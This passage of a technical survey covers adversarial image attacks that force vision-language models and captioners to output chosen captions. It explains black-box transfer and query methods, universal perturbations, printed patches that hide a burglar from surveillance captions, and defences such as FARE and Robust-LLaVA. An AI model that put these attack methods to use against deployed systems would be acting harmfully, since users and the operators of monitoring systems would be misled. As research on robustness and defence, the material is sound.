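Image matching worked better than matching the text directly on all six victim models, although text matching scored higher on the surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, unaltered pictures had an average similarity of 0.142 to the target sentence. Image matching raised this to 0.302 and text matching to 0.570. But the generated drawings of the target scored only 0.313, so a score of 0.570 doesn't mean the altered picture resembles the target scene unusually well. Text matching probably exploited peculiarities of that encoder, which other models need not share. Zhao, Pang and colleagues also suspect that overfitting explains its worse results on the victims.

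The table shows the average similarity between each victim model's response and the target sentence, measured with five CLIP text encoders. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the usual prompt was "what is the content of this image?"

| Victim | Unaltered picture | Text matching | Image matching | Image matching, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
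| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

These scores are not success rates, since a response to an unaltered picture, which has nothing to do with the target, already scores about 0.4. On LLaVA, image matching barely raised the score, from 0.388 to 0.400. Zhao, Pang and colleagues write that transfer alone can induce targeted responses with a high success rate, but that claim fits BLIP and UniDiffuser much better than LLaVA or Img2Prompt.

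One of the text-matching results is also doubtful. BLIP and BLIP-2 have identical scores to three decimals on all five text encoders, which looks like a copying error.

### What queries add

AttackVLM's second stage starts from the transferred picture and improves it by querying the victim. The attacker can't compute a gradient through a model they don't hold, but they can estimate one. They add a small random change to the picture, read the new response, and measure whether it has moved closer to the target sentence. If s(x) is the similarity between the response to picture x and the target, the estimate is

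gradient ≈ (1 / Nσ) Σₙ [ s(x + σuₙ) − s(x) ] uₙ

where each uₙ is a random pattern of changes, σ is a small step and N is the number of queries. Suppose the current similarity is 0.40, one pattern raises it to 0.43 and another lowers it to 0.39. The estimate adds 0.03 times the first pattern and subtracts 0.01 times the second.

Starting from a transferred picture probably helps because captions change in jumps. If a small change to the pixels leaves every word the same, the difference in the bracket is zero and the query provides no information. On UniDiffuser, Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried several ways of splitting a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 between the two stages, and a combination did better than either stage alone.

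Queries raised the score on every victim model, most of all on Img2Prompt, where transfer had achieved almost nothing. Some of the gain may come from the way it was measured, because the search maximises similarity under a CLIP text encoder and the reported score is also computed with CLIP text encoders. A response can score well on this measure even if a person wouldn't agree that it means the same thing as the target text.

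### Searching with nothing but the caption

*Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes AttackVLM as grey-box rather than black-box because it uses the victim model's own image encoder as the surrogate. In a test on ViT-GPT2, replacing that encoder with CLIP's removed nearly all of the attack's effect. For pictures made using both transfer and queries, the METEOR score against the target caption fell from 0.433 to 0.221, close to the 0.201 for unaltered pictures.

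Their own method uses only the victim's output text and has no access even to word probabilities. It has three stages.

1. Ask. The attacker names a theme, such as photography. The program makes many random changes to the picture, keeps those whose captions come closer to the theme, and collects the nouns, verbs and adjectives from these captions. The attacker writes the target sentence from this list.
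2. Attend. An ordinary image classifier, which serves as a surrogate for this stage only, estimates which regions of the picture matter most for the target. The search then makes larger changes there and smaller ones elsewhere.
3. Attack. The program keeps a population of altered pictures and repeatedly combines them. A new version replaces an old one if its caption is at least as close to the target, as measured by CLIP's text encoder.

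The combining step is differential evolution, which moves each picture part of the way towards the best one found so far and adds part of the difference between two others for variety. Suppose a pixel value is 120 in the current picture, 128 in the best, and 125 and 121 in the two others. With a factor of one half for both differences, the new value is 120 + ½(128 − 120) + ½(125 − 121) = 126.

| METEOR against the target | ViT-GPT2 | Show-Attend-and-Tell |
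|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0.201 | 0.210 |
| AttackVLM with the victim's encoder | 0.433 | 0.401 |
| Ask, Attend, Attack | 0.696 | 0.855 |
| Without Attend | 0.541 | 0.642 |
| Without Ask (random target words) | 0.398 | 0.364 |

A score of 0.855 means many captions must have come very close to the target wording. METEOR is a different measure from the one the search optimises, so this result is less circular than AttackVLM's.

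But most of the attack's success seems to depend on choosing easy target words, since with random ones it scored slightly below AttackVLM. The Ask stage limits the attacker to words that the captioner already produces for slightly altered versions of the picture, such as "man", "mirror" and "cell phone". These are enough for a false and possibly harmful caption like "a man is looking at a cell phone in a mirror", but they are unlikely to include the words needed for "Please reset your password".

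The changes to the images were also large. Zeng and colleagues define ε as the average change per pixel value, not the maximum, and these results are for an average of 25, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. The largest change must be at least 25, so the images exceed even a maximum-change limit of 16/255. At an average of 15, METEOR fell to 0.556 on ViT-GPT2 and 0.617 on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

AICAttack is another black-box attack on captioners, but it is untargeted, so it can spoil a caption without choosing what replaces it.

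### Better transfer to large models

Later work has mostly returned to transfer. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) adds captions to the search. At each step, a public captioner describes the current altered picture, and the attack combines the picture's features with the description's. It then moves the combined features towards those of the target picture and text, and away from those of the original picture and text. In one example, the descriptions go from "A bird in the park" to "Two young boys playing baseball on a field".

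They also replaced similarity scores with scores from a language model judge, such as GPT-4. The judge gives 1 if the response roughly matches the target and has the same main objects, 0.5 if it matches neither the target nor the original, and 0 if it still resembles the original. The reported success rate is the average of these scores, so a response unrelated to the target can count as half a success.

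Xie and colleagues also report how often the victim was fooled at all, including full successes, so the two outcomes can be separated. If S is the share of full successes and F is the share of cases where the victim was only fooled, the reported success rate is S + F/2 and the fooled rate is S + F. S is therefore twice the success rate minus the fooled rate.

| Victim, budget 8/255 | Reported targeted success | Fooled, including full successes | Implied full successes |
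|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

The last column is valid only if the published rates follow the paper's formula. The LLaVA results suggest that they do, because the success rate is slightly more than half the fooled rate for every attack in the comparison. If so, the attack almost never made LLaVA describe the target.

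Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models are much more robust to black-box attacks. Another explanation is that a single CLIP surrogate was too unlike LLaVA. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 32/255 hardly changed how similar LLaVA's responses were to the target, so the budget was probably not the obstacle.

*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, AttackVLM with one surrogate succeeded on 6 to 8% of pictures against LLaVA-13B, while three attacks that each used several surrogates succeeded on 48 to 90%. A perturbation that has to fool several encoders at once can't rely on the peculiarities of one. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the number of surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

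The 90% result comes from their own method, which combines AttackVLM's two kinds of matching. A generated drawing contains details that the target sentence never mentions, such as a dog's breed or the background, so matching the picture to the drawing can move the picture away from the sentence. Huang and colleagues found this conflict on 15.5% of pictures at the first step and on 83.5% by the end.

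When the two gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the image gradient that opposes the text gradient:

g′ = g_image − (g_image · g_text / ‖g_text‖²) g_text

The attack keeps the part of the image gradient that doesn't affect the match with the text and adds the text gradient to it. For example, if the text gradient is (1, 0) and the image gradient is (−2, 3), the attack keeps (0, 3) and adds (1, 0). On GPT-4o, this raised the success rate to 96%, from 92% for a plain weighted sum of the gradients.

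That last improvement may reflect only a couple of pictures. Huang and colleagues say they used 200, but every success rate in their tables is an even whole percentage. A sample of 200 would probably also give some odd percentages and half-percentages, so the rates may come from a sample of 50.

*VCP-Attack* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses several example pictures of the target and of the original subject instead of a single guide. It moves the altered picture's features towards those of the target examples and away from those of the original subject. It compares features only along the directions in which they vary most, which different encoders tend to share. At 16/255, average success was 94.2% on seven open models and 83.1% on three proprietary ones. Success on GPT-4o was 95.6%, so the other two proprietary models, a Claude and a Gemini model, averaged about 77%.

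In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seek finer control over what changes by using text prompts to locate one concept in the image encoder's features and move it towards another. They report success rates 36% higher on average than those of earlier attacks, on models including LLaVA and GPT-4o.

### What the success rates count

The rates for VCP-Attack and for Huang and colleagues' method look similar to Show-and-Fool's 95.8%, but they count something much easier.

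| Attack | Who or what decides | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, white-box | Comparison of strings | The caption is identical to the target |
| Chain of Attack | A language model such as GPT-4 | Same main objects; half credit for matching neither text |
| Text-guided refinement | GPT-4o | Similarity score above 0.3 |
| VCP-Attack | Qwen2.5-14B | The caption leans towards the target subject, not the original one |

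In one example of the attack by Huang and colleagues, the target was "A luggage cart topped with lots of luggage", and the altered picture produced a caption about "a futuristic, stylized blue luggage cart" against an abstract background. In another, the target described a red fire hydrant with vehicles behind it, and the caption described a row of industrial valves and yellow hydrants beside a fence. Both captions include the intended object, so they might count as successes if the target were only a keyword. Neither is close to the target sentence, and many readers would find the first odd.

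Although a threshold of 0.3 is low, it seems to separate captions related to the target from unrelated ones. Captions that still describe the original picture rarely pass it, since the single-surrogate attacks scored between 0% and 8% under the same judge. Passing the threshold doesn't establish that a caption gives the target's details correctly or reads like a normal description.

In the VCP-Attack test, by contrast, the judge sees the caption and two subjects, such as "zebra" and "cockatoo", and has to pick the one the caption leans towards. It answers twice, with the order of the options reversed, and the attack succeeds only if it picks the target both times. This guards against a habit of choosing the first option, but the judge still can't answer "neither" when a caption fits neither subject well. If the original picture shows a zebra and the caption is "White feathers in an abstract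 pattern", the judge would presumably choose "cockatoo", while Chain of Attack's judge might give the same caption only half credit.

Semantic match is a reasonable measure of success when the attacker wants a false description, but not when the target is a web address or an instruction. None of these black-box papers reports how often the victim model produced the exact target sentence. The transfer methods, like other feature-matching methods, give the attacker little control over wording.

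The 94.2% and 83.1% results therefore show that an attacker without access to the model can often change a caption's subject to a chosen one, but not that the attacker can choose the whole sentence.

### Which models have researchers tested?

Most of this work tested proprietary models that are already old. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 with M-Attack-V2, an improved version of an earlier transfer attack. They reported a keyword matching rate as well as a success rate. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% of pictures against GPT-5, 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% against Claude 4, compared with 98%, 83% and 8% for the earlier version.

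Results differ much more between vendors than between the two versions of the attack. Claude 4's image encoder may be less like the surrogates, or its decoder may be less affected by altered features, but checking either explanation requires access to the model.

The most recent models attacked are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on which VCP-Attack averaged 75.3%. That average could hide a similar gap between vendors. None of these papers tests the frontier models of late 2026, so it is unknown how well those models resist black-box targeted captions. Success on GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that newer models resist by default, but the Claude 4 result shows that success on one company's model does not reliably predict success on another's.

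## Can one perturbation serve for every image, or work as a printed patch?

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes δ once and can then add it to any picture. Someone who controls a channel that carries many images could add it to all of them with almost no extra computation. A printed version could change the captions of a camera's video without the attacker altering any files.

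To make one, the attacker collects some training images x₁, …, xₙ and minimises the average loss over them:

minimise (1/n) Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ, ŷ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Averaging the loss over many pictures filters out changes that help on only a few. Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the loss by 3 on the first of ten pictures and raises it by 1 on each of the other nine. An attack on the first picture alone would brighten the pixel, but a universal attack on all ten would not, because the total loss would rise by 6.

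A universal perturbation can still overfit its training images, so researchers test it on held-out images, which played no part in making it.

Some universal attacks cause errors without controlling which wrong output the model gives. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, learns one perturbation for images and one word substitution for texts, which together make a model match images with the wrong texts. Forcing a specific output seems much harder. In Liu and Lao's test, the universal images changed most responses but hardly ever inserted the target.

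### From training images to new ones

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, measured how well targeted perturbations carry over to new images. Their method, TarVRoM-Attack, is a transfer attack on proprietary models that matches features on several surrogate encoders. For each of 100 target pictures from COCO, they computed a perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. Their problem definition gives 16/255 as an example budget.

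FOA-Attack, an earlier method that makes a separate perturbation for each image, succeeded against GPT-4o on 93.0% of the original photographs, but on only 3.3% of new photographs when the same perturbations were added to them. In one example, the perturbation relied on shadows in the original photograph to suggest a cat, and it failed on a different picture.

The number of training photographs matters a great deal. The table shows TarVRoM-Attack's success on GPT-4o.

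| Training photographs | Success on these photographs | Success on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 61.7% |

Success on new photographs was still rising at 20, so a larger training set would probably help further.

Part of the difficulty is that the gradient is noisy, because each step of the basic attack uses a random training photograph, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target picture. TarVRoM-Attack compares each crop of the photograph with four crops of the target, one of them centred where the surrogate's attention is highest. Averaging over m independent target crops divides the variance from the random target crops by m. The attack also gives more weight to the parts of a photograph that already resemble the target. These changes raised the success rate on new photographs from 38.0% to 52.0%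 on GPT-4o.

The rest of the gain came from a better starting point. Lu and colleagues first learned a perturbation that adapts quickly to many targets, then refined it for each one, which raised success to 61.7%. The algorithm as published learns the starting point from the same pool of targets that it later attacks. This may have helped, although they report that the method also works well on targets outside the pool.

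An attack counts as a success if a language model judge gives the victim's captions for the altered and target pictures a similarity score above 0.3. Lu and colleagues also checked for three keywords per target.

| Victim, new photographs | Success | At least one keyword | All three keywords | Best competing universal attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 52.0% | 9.9% | 38.0% |
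| Gemini 2.0 | 56.7% | 52.6% | 9.9% | 36.8% |
| Claude | 15.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% | 10.9% |

On GPT-4o, more captions passed the similarity test than contained any of the keywords, so at least 15% of the successes contained none, perhaps because they used synonyms. The average similarity over all captions, including failures, was 0.27. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes would average only about 0.44. The attack often moves a caption towards the target's subject but rarely reproduces the details.

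Universality is probably not the main reason for the low success on Claude, because FOA-Attack's success rate there was only 18.0% even on the photographs it had optimised.

### Seven squares on BLIP

A universal perturbation can also be strong but confined to a small area. In *CaptionFool*, Swapnil Parekh tests this on BLIP, a transformer-based captioning model. BLIP's encoder divides a 384-by-384-pixel image into 576 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which Parekh calls patches. He counts 577, presumably because the encoder adds one token for the whole image. The attack has three steps.

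1. Run BLIP on a batch of photographs with the target text, and average the encoder's attention into one score per square.
2. Find the highest-scoring squares in each photograph, and keep the positions that come up most often across the batch. The attack alters the same positions in every picture.
3. Optimise the pixels in those squares for 150 steps, to make "a picture of a" followed by the target word more probable. A small extra term in the loss acts on the encoder's attention.

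The third step needs gradients, so the attacker must have the victim model's weights. Parekh tested only BLIP and left transfer to other models for later work.

He made the perturbations with 20 photographs from Flickr and tested them on 50 COCO images, using 28 target words. The averages below come from the paper's results for individual words.

| Target words | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares |
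|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inoffensive words | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| 11 offensive words | 45% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 offensive slang terms | 34% | 76% | 95% |

The paper's headline success rate with seven squares is 94–96%. The 96% is its printed average for the offensive words, but the individual results average 93%. The gap is larger with three squares, where the paper prints an average of 61% for the same words and the individual results average 45%. Neither error changes the main finding that seven squares worked on most of the test images for every word, with a lowest rate of 82%.

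The paper doesn't define success, so it's less clear what counts as a working attack. It describes the attack as producing arbitrary target captions, but some of its sample outputs, such as "a balloon with a heart on it" and "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", contain the target words "balloon" and "bottle" without the rest of the target text. The success rates therefore probably measure whether the caption contains a keyword, and they don't show that seven squares can make the model produce a whole target sentence for every image.

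The attack can also reach words outside ordinary descriptions. It succeeded on 94% of the images with "eschew" and with "embonpoint", and few photographs would lead a captioner to either word. The paper says that none of the inoffensive words occur in COCO's training captions, but this can't be right for "cake" and "bottle", which are among COCO's object categories.

Parekh included slang because a word-list filter may miss terms that aren't on its list. Parekh measured how often BLIP produced the slang terms but didn't run the captions through a filter, so the claim that the captions evade moderation is plausible but untested.

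### A strong patch or a faint pattern?

In *One Patch to Rule Them All*, a summary for general readers, Parekh writes that the altered images look identical to humans. This is hard to reconcile with the method. CaptionFool adapts an earlier attack, Patch-Fool, which puts no limit on how much a pixel inside the chosen squares can change and produces noisy patches. CaptionFool does limit the changes, but the paper doesn't give the limit. On a picture displayed 12 centimetres wide, each square would be five millimetres across, so a viewer would probably notice seven squares of strong noise.

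A small patch can hold about as much total change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, as a faint perturbation of the whole picture. Seven squares contain 5,376 pixel values, and changing each by half the full scale gives a norm of about 37. Changing all 442,368 values in the picture by 16/255 of the full scale gives about 42. The patch is easier to see because its change is concentrated in a small area.

Parekh also tested a version that scatters the changes over single pixels to look more natural. It needed far more altered pixels than the 1,792 in seven squares. With 50,000, about a third of the picture, it averaged 95% on six of the words, and with 30,000 it averaged 62%. Concentrating the changes in a few squares may help because each square enters the encoder as a unit, and the attack picks the squares that receive the most attention.

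An attacker can also limit both the area and the strength of the noise. In *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, Kwon and Kim (2022) add a minimal amount of noise to one chosen region of a picture. They report that this misled a captioner with a recurrent decoder on COCO images, with little distortion. The attack makes noise for a specific picture, so it isn't universal, but it could avoid the parts viewers are most likely to examine, such as faces.

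### What a camera does to a perturbation

Another advantage of a patch over a faint pattern is that it can survive outside a computer. A physical attacker has to print the perturbation and rely on someone else's camera to photograph it, and both steps change the pixels.

Printing and distance blur neighbouring pixels together. Suppose every pixel in an area has the value 120, and a perturbation alternately adds and subtracts 4, so that 124 and 116 sit side by side. If the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers four printed ones, it records about 120 everywhere and the perturbation disappears.

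Changes in lighting rescale the pixel values. If the scene gets 20% darker, a pixel value of 120 drops to 96 and a perturbation of 4 shrinks to 3.2. The drop of 24 is six times the original perturbation. Viewing the print at an angle moves and squeezes the pattern, so its parts no longer reach the encoder in the positions the attacker planned.

In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) designed a printed patch to withstand such changes. In their scenario, a burglar wears the patch on a jacket, and a surveillance system that should log "A man in black is opening the door" instead logs "A bird is flying over a body of water".

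To limit the damage from camera blur, the attack penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A pixel that differs by 3 from the one below it and by 4 from the one to its right adds √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the penalty, while a uniform area adds nothing. The penalty therefore pushes the optimiser towards smoother areas of colour, which lose less when blurred.

At each training step, they also paste the patch at a random position on a different image and randomly vary its size, rotation, brightness and contrast. This technique, called expectation over transformation, extends the universal objective to average over positions and camera conditions as well as images.

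### Making the captioner attend to the patch

Zhang and colleagues first tried patches that fool only the image encoder's classifier, one targeting the label "bus" and another targeting "bird". When they pasted these onto 1,000 photographs, "bus" appeared in 40.4% of captions and "bird" in 32.1%. Often the target word appeared alongside the original content, as in "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass."

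CAPatch therefore optimizes its patch through the whole captioner. It uses the same kind of margin loss as Show-and-Fool to make each target word score highest, and adds a term that draws the captioner's attention to the patch. This term applies only to words that depend on the picture, such as nouns and verbs, and only until the patch receives 35% of the attention. When the patch received too much attention, the captioner produced the repetitive caption "A bird is flying over a bird".

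Bottom-up Top-down, one of the three captioners they attacked, has an encoder that runs an object detector and passes on features only from the regions where the detector finds something. A patch outside those regions has no effect, so the attack on this captioner includes another term that makes the detector propose more regions containing the patch.

In digital tests, a patch covering 6.25% of the picture replaced the caption in 90% of attempts on Show-Attend-and-Tell, 85% on SCST and 65% on Bottom-up Top-down, averaged over six target sentences. The test set had 5,000 images that the attack had not trained on.

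The paper is inconsistent about what counts as replacing the caption. In some places the model must produce the chosen sentence, while in others any completely irrelevant sentence is enough. The results suggest the test was fairly strict. A patch made with Show-and-Fool's method removed words for people from 23.1% of captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell but scored 0% for replacing the caption, which would be surprising if any irrelevant caption counted.

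The picture's content still affects whether the patch works. On SCST, a smaller patch, covering 4% of the picture, succeeded 87.5% of the time when the largest object filled at most a tenth of the picture, but only 42.9% when it filled at least nine tenths. Unlike a per-image attack, a universal patch can't be tailored to a large object, so it has to affect the caption more strongly than the object does.

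### The printed patch on video

For the physical tests, Zhang and colleagues printed the bird patch on paper, 30 centimetres square, and attached it to the clothes of four volunteers. They filmed each volunteer with an iPhone 12 for five seconds at each of five resolutions, with the patch filling about 5% of the picture. SCST then captioned every frame. The last column shows how often the caption contained no word for a person.

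| Video resolution | Caption replaced | Person missing from caption |
|---|---|---|
| 360p | 16.7% | 76.8% |
| 480p | 68.9% | 86.5% |
| 720p | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| 1080p | 94.5% | 100% |
| 4K | 95.4% | 100% |

The paper's headline rate of 73.1% is the average of the middle column, so it is too low for a modern camera and far too high for a poor one. A burglar may only need to hide the person, not produce the bird sentence, and hiding the person usually worked even at 360p. At that resolution, however, the captions still mentioned the volunteer in a dark blue jacket in about 91% of frames.

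The 150 frames in each clip are also nearly identical, so these percentages describe four people in a few settings more than 150 separate trials per clip.

Lighting had less effect than resolution. At 1080p, the patch replaced the caption in 93% to 99% of frames at light levels from 130 to 1,100 lux. In a nearly dark hallway, at 2 lux, it still did so in 78.7% of frames. Distance mattered because the patch looks smaller from farther away. Success stayed above 80% from 0.9 to 2.9 metres, as the patch shrank from 25% to 2.9% of the frame. A longer lens extended the range to 8.7 metres.

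There is less evidence on angle. Zhang and colleagues rotated the patch digitally by up to 10 degrees, and patches wider than 140 pixels still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This corresponds to tilting the paper while it faces the camera. They didn't test what happens when the wearer turns sideways, which makes the patch look narrower and may hide part of it. The attack assumes that the wearer knows where the camera is and faces it.

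A burglar is also unlikely to have the surveillance system's weights. Zhang and colleagues made a patch on one captioner and tested it digitally on others with the same type of encoder. The patch replaced the caption in 31.3% of cases on average and hid the person in 70.1%. All of these captioners have recurrent decoders, and Zhang and colleagues left transformer decoders for later work.

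## Which defences stop forced captions?

The best-tested defence against forced captions is to replace the image encoder. A change too faint to see can greatly alter the features an ordinary encoder produces, so developers train the replacement to produce nearly the same features with and without the change. Other defences leave the model unchanged and try to disrupt the perturbation or detect altered pictures.

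Any of these defences can look strong in a test just because the attacker didn't know about it. The results therefore depend on whether researchers attacked the defended system itself or reused pictures made for an undefended one.

### Training the encoder on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on the current encoder to find the most damaging perturbation for each training picture, then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage.

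An earlier method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet labels to train the encoder to keep matching an attacked picture to the text of its correct label. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Robust CLIP* that this protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's categories. They also note that TeCoA relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector, whereas LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vector at its original length. After TeCoA training, their language models may therefore receive features unlike those they were trained to use.

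Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels. It looks for the encoder φ that solves

minimise Σᵢ max ‖φ(zᵢ) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖₂², where each maximum is over all zᵢ with ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the fixed, original CLIP encoder, xᵢ is a training picture, and zᵢ is any version of it within the budget. Suppose a photograph's horse, dog and grass features are 5, 4 and 6, and the worst perturbation moves them to 0, 6 and 1, a squared distance of 54. After training, the worst perturbation might move them only to 4.5, 4.3 and 5.6, a squared distance of 0.5.

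The unaltered picture is also within the budget, so the same objective keeps the new encoder's features for clean pictures close to the original encoder's. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps per picture and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

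They then attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B through each encoder in turn, so the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. The targeted test used 10,000 APGD steps and six target texts, with 25 pictures for each text. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the exact target. The table also gives CIDEr scores on COCO for clean pictures and for a separate untargeted attack.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean CIDEr | Target forced, 2/255 | Target forced, 4/255 | CIDEr, untargeted, 2/255 | CIDEr, untargeted, 4/255 |
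|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 0% | 3.3% | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 0% | 0% | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 0% | 0% | 57.1 | 40.9 |

With the original encoder, the attack forced every target caption on every picture. A FARE encoder trained at 4/255 stopped all the attacks but lowered the caption score on clean images by about 11%. Training at 2/255 lowered the score by only about 5%, but three of 150 attacks succeeded.

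Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, even if the attempts were independent. But a drop from 100% is far too large to be chance, and running the search for 10,000 steps makes it less likely that the attacks failed only because the search stopped too early.

### Blocking a sentence is easier than keeping the caption right

FARE's 0% can make the model's captions seem safer than they are, because an attacker who doesn't need a particular sentence can still do a lot of damage. An untargeted attack at the same budget of 4/255 lowered the same model's score from 102.4 to 40.9.

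Some captions from the targeted test show the same problem. One picture showed a yellow train, and the target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." With the TeCoA encoder, LLaVA described the attacked picture as "A yellow bus is parked at a gas station." It described an attacked picture of two horses in the snow as "A black dog is standing in the snow." Both captions count as successful defences because neither contains the target. With FARE, the captions for these pictures mentioned a train and a horse.

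One reason for the gap is that a wrong caption can be much closer to the right one than the target is. Suppose the features that produce a caption about a bus are 3 units away from those of the train picture, and the features that produce the stock-market message are 20 units away. If a perturbation can move an undefended encoder's features by 30 units, it can produce either caption. If adversarial training cuts this to 5, the perturbation can still produce the bus caption but not the message.

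Exact match widens the gap further, because a defence only has to change one word to make the attack fail. An attacker who can force each word of an eight-word target independently with a probability of 0.99 gets the whole sentence 92% of the time. If the defence lowers that probability to 0.7, the attacker gets the whole sentence only 6% of the time, although they still control most of the words.

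How much of the caption survives also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Schlarmann and colleagues altered pictures to spoil the captions of LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, then gave them to LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. The captions scored 115.5, as good as on clean pictures. When they attacked the defended model directly at the same budget, the score was 31.0. FARE therefore protects captions very well against an attacker who prepares pictures on ordinary CLIP, but much less well against one who has the FARE encoder, which anyone can download.

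### More adversarial training, and earlier

FARE repairs an encoder that was trained almost entirely without attacks. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead used encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures from the start, with billion-scale web data, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Malik's team trained LLaVA around these encoders so that its language side could adapt to the new features.

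The larger of their two models scored 110.4 on clean COCO pictures, compared with 117.3 for FARE and 126.5 for ordinary CLIP. Under a strong untargeted attack, the new model scored 76.6 at 4/255 and 47.1 at 8/255, while FARE scored 35.1 and 18.0. The new model is much more robust than FARE but loses more quality on clean pictures. Malik, Shamshad and their co-authors report that it also resists targeted attacks better. These tests, too, attacked the defended model itself.

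In June 2026, Malik and colleagues, all of whom had worked on Robust-LLaVA, found that much of the drop in performance on clean pictures probably came from the final round of training on ImageNet. With an encoder that had skipped this round, LLaVA scored 122.7 on clean COCO pictures and 57.2 under the strong attack at 8/255, compared with 106.3 and 43.9 with an encoder of the same size that had gone through it. Learning to classify ImageNet pictures seems to make an encoder discard detail that a captioner needs.

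The main model, called aligned, uses a smaller encoder without the ImageNet round, with LLaVA trained around it in the usual way. In a second, adversarially trained version, training adjusts the language model and projection layer to produce the right response while the whole of LLaVA is attacked at 4/255. The encoder stays fixed.

They tested these models with the 10,000-step targeted attack that had made ordinary LLaVA produce the attacker's chosen caption almost every time. The table shows their description of the targeted results at 8/255, alongside COCO scores for clean pictures and for their strongest untargeted attack.

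| LLaVA with | Clean CIDEr | CIDEr, untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | success near 100% |
| FARE (4/255) | 108.7 | 17.9 | largely successful |
| Aligned model | 120.3 | 53.1 | suppressed |
| Aligned and adversarially trained | 112.8 | 56.2 | suppressed |

When the budget was doubled, FARE largely failed, even at blocking the target. This isn't surprising, since its training covered changes only up to 4/255. Malik and colleagues describe its resistance as partial even at lower budgets, whereas the 2024 test recorded no successful attacks at 4/255. Malik's group used different targets and had retrained FARE for images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224, which gives the attacker 2.25 times as many values to change. It's unclear which of these differences matters.

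Malik and colleagues also scored the captions from the targeted test. Caption quality collapsed with ordinary CLIP as the attack succeeded, but stayed good with the two new models, where the attack failed. So a defence can block the target and largely preserve the caption, at least in a test with 75 attempts per budget. The models are still vulnerable to the untargeted attack, which cut even the adversarially trained model's score to half its clean value.

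The aligned model looks like the better trade-off for captioning. It scores one point lower than ordinary CLIP on COCO, though on Flickr30k the score drops further, from 79.4 to 71.9. Adversarial training of the whole model then gains 3 points under attack on COCO but loses 7.5 on clean pictures. Malik and colleagues call the loss on clean pictures minimal because the average they report over both datasets falls only from 96.1 to 92.1, but the individual scores they print average 88.8.

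Adversarial training of the whole model fails with an ordinary encoder. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strong attack was zero. The language side can't produce the right caption if a faint perturbation has already removed the relevant information from the encoder's features.

### Adding noise to incoming pictures

A defender who can't retrain the model can add random noise to every picture before captioning it. The noise disrupts the attacker's perturbation, which depends on a precise combination of many small changes, but the main content of the photograph survives. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as they added noise. Caption scores on attacked pictures rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of hardened models, and scores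 on clean pictures fell little.

They also tested an attacker who expected the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies, as makers of printed patches do over camera conditions. Noise still helped, but they caution that the benefit doesn't extend to an attacker who knows everything about the defence and adapts to it. The attacks in these tests were also untargeted. Warning ordinary LLaVA in the prompt that the picture might be altered helped only marginally.

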